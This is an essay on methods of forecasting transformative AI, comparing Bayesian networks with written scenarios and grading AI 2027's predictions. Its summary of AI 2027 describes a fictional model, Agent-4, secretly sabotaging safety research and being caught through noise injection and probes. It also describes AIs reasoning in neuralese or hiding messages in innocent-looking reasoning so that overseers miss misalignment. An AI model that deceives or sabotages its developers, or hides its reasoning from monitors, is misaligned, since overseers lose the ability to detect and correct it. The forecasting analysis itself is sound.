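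The AI Futures Project built some correlations into its December model. Inputs that make AI's coding improve quickly tend to come with inputs that make its research taste improve quickly, so early arrival of a superhuman coder is correlated with fast takeoff. Takeoff accelerated at least as strongly as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this correlation was right, because if the Automated Coder comes late, companies will have accumulated huge amounts of computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

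The same problem affects conclusions that people draw by changing one input at a time. In Davidson's model, widening the gap while holding everything else fixed makes takeoff slower but brings full automation forward, because AI starts helping with research sooner. Critics objected that people can't infer from this what to expect if takeoff turns out to be slow. Takeoff might be slow because companies find it hard to fit AI into their work, and the same difficulty would make AI less useful in research. If that input changes too, the model can produce both a slower takeoff and later full automation.

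A modeller can handle this by arranging the inputs in a small Bayesian network. "How hard is it to automate the last tasks?" could be a parent of the gap, of β and of v, and each simulation would sample the parent first. The equations would describe how AI progress works, and the network would describe which combinations of inputs its author finds believable. The network's arrows wouldn't need to be causal. Experts who disagree about whether early arrival goes with fast takeoff can also assign different probabilities at the parent node and rerun the same equations.

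## What graphs add to written scenarios, and what they lose

Each run of a simulation gives every quantity a single value in every year. A written scenario similarly gives a single value to each node it covers, while a graph gives a probability to every combination of values.

The chain rule gives the probability of a scenario. Ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, make a story with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its ending may be far likelier, because other paths can lead there. Suppose the tenth step is the ending, and it would still happen half the time if any of the first nine failed. All nine happen about 13.4% of the time (0.8⁹), so the probability of the ending is

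0.134 × 0.8 + 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.54.

A critic who shows that the story will probably go wrong somewhere has therefore said little against its ending.

A writer who picks the most likely event at each step can also miss the most likely story. Suppose a treaty has a 60% chance of passing. If it passes, countries have a 55% chance of obeying it, and if it fails, they have a 95% chance of racing. The writer would choose the story in which the treaty passes and countries obey it, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.55 = 33%. The story in which it fails and they race is more likely, at 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%.

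### *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario about transformative AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI models to help develop the next:

- **Early 2026.** Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster.
- **Mid-2026.** China begins merging its AI research into a single national effort.
- **February 2027.** China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model.
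- **March 2027.** Agent-3 is a superhuman coder.
- **By October 2027.** Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. Somebody leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

The story then splits into two endings. Its authors first wrote a "race" ending, which they found most plausible. They then added a "slowdown" ending to show how humans might stay in control, but they don't recommend either as a plan.

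AI 2027 gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal, while conceding that its story is only one of many possible futures. It was written one period at a time, then scrapped and written again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the work.

A written scenario has to put the arrival of a superhuman coder in a particular month, while a node in a graph can represent a whole range of dates. AI 2027 puts AGI in 2027 because its authors considered that the most likely single year, although their medians were later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the story. The authors also thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower.

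### A graph of the theft

In October 2027, the people who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that China's leading company is only two months behind. The theft in February helped to keep it close. A reader might conclude that better security would have prevented the crisis, but the story doesn't show what would have happened without the theft. A graph has to include that case. Here is one with invented numbers:

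| | China steals the weights | China doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance that a rival is close behind | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chance that the company presses on | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The last row assumes that the company presses on 70% of the time with a close rival and 30% of the time without one. The path in the story (a theft, a close rival and a company that presses on) has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 25%. The overall chance that the company presses on is 59%. If China never steals the weights, the story can't come true, but the chance that the company presses on falls only to 54%.

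Part of the scenario could be drawn as another small graph. In the story, Agent-3 reasons in long lists of numbers, called "neuralese", that people can't easily read. The authors say two other developments could have a similar effect: AIs might learn to think in artificial languages, or training might teach them to hide messages in reasoning that looks innocent. They write that if AIs still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be more optimistic. In the graph, neuralese, artificial languages and hidden messages would be three possible parents of "people can't read the AI's reasoning", which would be a parent of "people miss the misalignment". Without probabilities, a reader can't tell how much of the danger depends on these nodes.

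### What the story adds

A graph can include only the nodes that somebody has thought of, and writing a story is a good way to think of more. *AI 2027* makes this case for writing a scenario, reporting that describing the whole picture led its authors to notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes to change their minds about how likely something was.

For example, China's spies think they can steal a model only once, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards. They must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may be unable to reach. A yes-or-no node for the theft would show whether it happened but not the choice behind it. That choice matters to anyone planning OpenBrain's defences, since news of a coming security upgrade might prompt an earlier theft.

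The discovery of Agent-4's disloyalty is another example. Adding random noise to the model *improves* its work on some safety research, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also raise alarms, but they have raised false ones before. The safety team wants to stop using the model, and managers reply that the evidence is circumstantial and the rival is close. Someone drawing a graph from scratch might have given "the company detects misalignment" only two values, yes and no. The story suggests a third, in which the company has worrying but inconclusive evidence, and the decision may be hardest in that case.

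The order of events and the actors' motives are also easier to follow in prose. A graph can represent them with decision nodes and a copy of each node for every period, but few readers would read all of such a graph.

### How the predictions have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the other predictions for 2025 to be on schedule. In July they raised the 65% estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%.

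| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| $38 billion in annualised revenue by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| A leading company 3–9 months ahead of the others | A lead of 0–2 months among American companies |
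| China merges its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

A single figure for the pace hides a lot of variation. The SWE-bench score rose from 72% by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13, while revenue grew faster than predicted. The figure also depends on the method of averaging. Across the 15 predictions for 2025, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category, which gave 58–66%. In a graph, those seven predictions would share a parent, and success on all of them would count as little more than one success.

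Kokotajlo makes a new forecast by stretching the story's timeline to match the pace. At 75% of the predicted speed, an event 20 months into the story takes about 27 months. He therefore put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the true pace was 60%. The calculation treats the speed of AI progress as a single parent of everything in the story. That is reasonable for benchmark scores, but a government's decision to centralise research doesn't simply move a third later when models improve more slowly, and it may never happen.

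The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss. The largest numerical error was in how important the public would consider AI, though the group suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. The miss on China matters less to the ending than it seems to, because the top American companies are closer together than the story assumed, and a company could feel pressure from a close rival without any theft.

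By November the comparison had changed again. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was multiplying the pace of AI progress by about 1.7. That put AI's contribution to research, previously one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, five months ahead of it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. However, METR would not be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

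An independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, gives each prediction one of six grades: confirmed, ahead, on track, behind, emerging or not yet testable. No grade means "wrong", so an event that never happens could stay "behind" for years, whereas a graph node that says the event will happen by a certain date becomes false once that date passes.

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote that the earlier scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its political, geopolitical and cultural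 predictions mostly did not, although Kokotajlo did foresee sweeping American controls on chip exports. If the pattern holds, readers should trust the early chapters of *AI 2027* more than the later ones, where the outcome depends on what governments and a committee decide.

### Why detail persuades

People often find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although adding a detail cannot raise a story's probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked 115 people, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland,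 and their average answer was 0.47%.

The invasion is only one way for relations to break down, so a breakdown with an invasion can't be more probable than a breakdown for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of rating it more probable the *conjunction fallacy*. Each group saw only one version, so no participant gave contradictory answers. Someone reading a single scenario also has no simpler version to compare it with. A graph provides that comparison because the forecaster must also give the chance of a breakdown without an invasion, and the total chance of a breakdown can't be smaller than either part.

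When a graph reduces to a chain of premises, the multiple-stage fallacy can make the product of their probabilities too low, whereas a written scenario can make the outcome seem too likely. A forecaster who uses both should therefore expect them to err in opposite directions.

Philip Tetlock found that writing several scenarios doesn't solve the problem. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists on Canada and Japan imagined in detail how various mutually exclusive futures might come about. Each future then seemed likelier to them, and the probabilities they gave added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who are flexible and self-critical and otherwise tended to forecast best.

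A conditional probability table prevents this, because each row must add up to one. But rescaling the numbers doesn't restore the expert's original estimates. Suppose an expert gives three futures 50%, 30% and 20%, and after an afternoon of writing scenarios gives them 60%, 45% and 35%. Dividing by the new total of 140% yields 43%, 32% and 25%. The most likely future has lost seven points, although the expert has learned nothing about the world. It would be safer to record the expert's probabilities before anyone starts writing.

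### The case for scenarios without probabilities

Scenario planners would reply that this is the wrong standard for their work. Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Shell, argued in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that the purpose of scenarios was to change how managers saw the world. Planners in this tradition usually write two to four stories and don't assign them probabilities, because managers who saw probabilities would prepare only for the most likely story. Before the oil crisis of 1973, Shell's planners had described a future in which producing countries restricted supply. According to Wack, managers who had thought through this scenario understood what was happening when the crisis came.

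One success, reported by the planner himself, is weak evidence that the method works. The argument for leaving out probabilities is stronger when some action would help in every scenario, because then nobody needs to know which scenario is most likely. Protecting model weights from theft may be such an action. But most preparations help in only some scenarios. The city in an earlier example, which could spend $30 million to save $100 million, should do so only if transformative AI has more than a 30% chance of arriving in time. If the city spends the money without discussing probabilities, it is still acting as if the chance is above 30%.

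J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to combine the two methods in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners write several scenarios, then derive a cluster of short-term questions from each. Forecasters estimate probabilities for these questions and revise them as news arrives. Their probabilities indicate which scenario the world seems to be approaching. This ties the scenarios to evidence and helps forecasters focus on questions that matter.

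A question helps distinguish between scenarios only if its answer is more likely in one than in another. Suppose a planner gives equal chances to a "national race", in which China centralises its AI research, and a "commercial race", in which it doesn't. In *AI 2027*, China sends over 80% of its new AI chips to a single zone. If something similar has a 70% chance in the national race and a 10% chance in the commercial race, seeing it raises the probability of the national race from 50% to 87.5%. If AI revenue has a 90% chance of doubling in the national race and an 85% chance in the commercial race, seeing it double raises that probability from 50% to only 51%. Much of the evidence supporting *AI 2027*'s revenue forecasts does similarly little to support its wider scenario, because high revenue also fits a world in which AI is very useful but never escapes human control.

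### Objections to putting numbers on AI risk

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the numbers themselves. They argue that a probability can rest on past frequencies, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using craters and physics. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for extinction by AI, so estimates rest on judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates.

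Small probabilities are hard to check even when there are many cases. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 90% if the second is. If none happens, the result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5, and with human extinction there isn't even one useful trial.

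Defenders of forecasting answer that people who avoid giving probabilities usually express likelihood in vague language instead. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, reported an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned widely different percentages to phrases such as "probably". Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that restricting AI could increase the risk. This claim compares the risk under two policies, so they are relying on a judgement about probabilities even though they state none.

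Defenders also point out that people can forecast events without close precedents. In December 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. Over the same weeks, commentators in major outlets were still predicting no invasion. It began on February 24. This is good evidence that a regularly updated probability can summarise scattered news. It doesn't show that people can forecast events decades away, since these forecasters could watch an army assembling.

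The objection applies most strongly to a graph's last node. Someone who doesn't trust an estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 can still use the same graph to forecast whether AI will pass a test next year, and to see how that result should affect the graph's other forecasts.

#### Ignorance and chance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that people want a measure of risk but argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. The paper, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, begins with a die. An observer has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. There are then three answers to questions about rolling a star:

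- **Belief**, the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6, because one side definitely has a star.
- **Plausibility**, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against, is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank.
- **Probability** might be 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen so far.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. Lohn applies this to the 2023 collaboration, in which sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics might see strong evidence against it (a weight of 49.95%) and count the other 50% as ignorance. The concerned group might see almost no evidence against it (0.15%) and count 99.8% as ignorance. Lohn divides the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence for and against it, which gives probabilities of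 0.1% and 25%. The groups would then be disagreeing about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and suspects from the groups' stated reasons that their Beliefs differed too.

A Bayesian network can also keep ignorance and randomness apart. For the die, "number of stars on the hidden sides" becomes a parent of "the roll shows a star". If k hidden sides have stars, the chance of rolling one is (1 + k)/6, which ranges from 1/6 (the Belief) to 4/6 (the Plausibility). But the network also needs a probability for each value of k, while Lohn's approach lets an analyst decline to give one. Declining is more honest when nobody has any idea what the hidden sides look like, though a person who has to bet on the die will still need a number.

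Combining experts is harder. Suppose two of them are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will occur. The combined result depends on what the analyst does with the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which published rule the analyst applies:

| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
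| All evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming. The 4.2% also depends on an unstated assumption. Bayes' theorem gives that figure if catastrophe had a 50% chance before either expert spoke, which makes both opinions reassuring. If the starting probability was 10%, both experts have found reasons for more concern, and combining their independent evidence gives about 28%. A network would show the starting probability in its own node, where a critic could question it.

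Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. People who draw influence diagrams could ask the same questions at each node, because two nodes at 50% may look identical even though one rests on plenty of conflicting evidence and the other on none.

### What the forecasting record shows

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. What the leaders predicted for the next six months mostly happened within six to 18 months. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

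Forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

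Forecasters have overestimated some AI developments and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. But the respondents expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn.

Evidence that superforecasters underestimate benchmark scores can't be applied directly to forecasts of catastrophe. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's six premises already thought it likely that very capable AI would be built, and their low overall probability of catastrophe came from the last three premises. The benchmark evidence is relevant to the early nodes of such a graph, but much less relevant to whether people would lose control of the systems.

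Counting correct forecasts also overstates the evidence for a forecaster when the forecasts all depend on the same uncertain event. Suppose ten predictions will all come true if the fast trend since 2024 continues, and all fail if it doesn't. An optimist gives the trend a 60% chance of continuing and a sceptic gives it 20%. If all ten come true, the evidence favours the optimist by a factor of only 3, because all ten depended on whether the trend continued. Treating them as separate successes would give a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

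The scoring also doesn't test whether graphs improve forecasts, because nobody assigned forecasters at random to use one, and the groups differed in what they knew and what they stood to gain. Company leaders could see unreleased models, for example. *AI 2027* used trend extrapolation, a simulation model, tabletop exercises and a written story, so its good result can't be credited to any one of these. It also reported a most likely year, while most of the other forecasts gave medians. The most likely year is the earlier of the two, so it was bound to look better in a period of unexpectedly fast progress.
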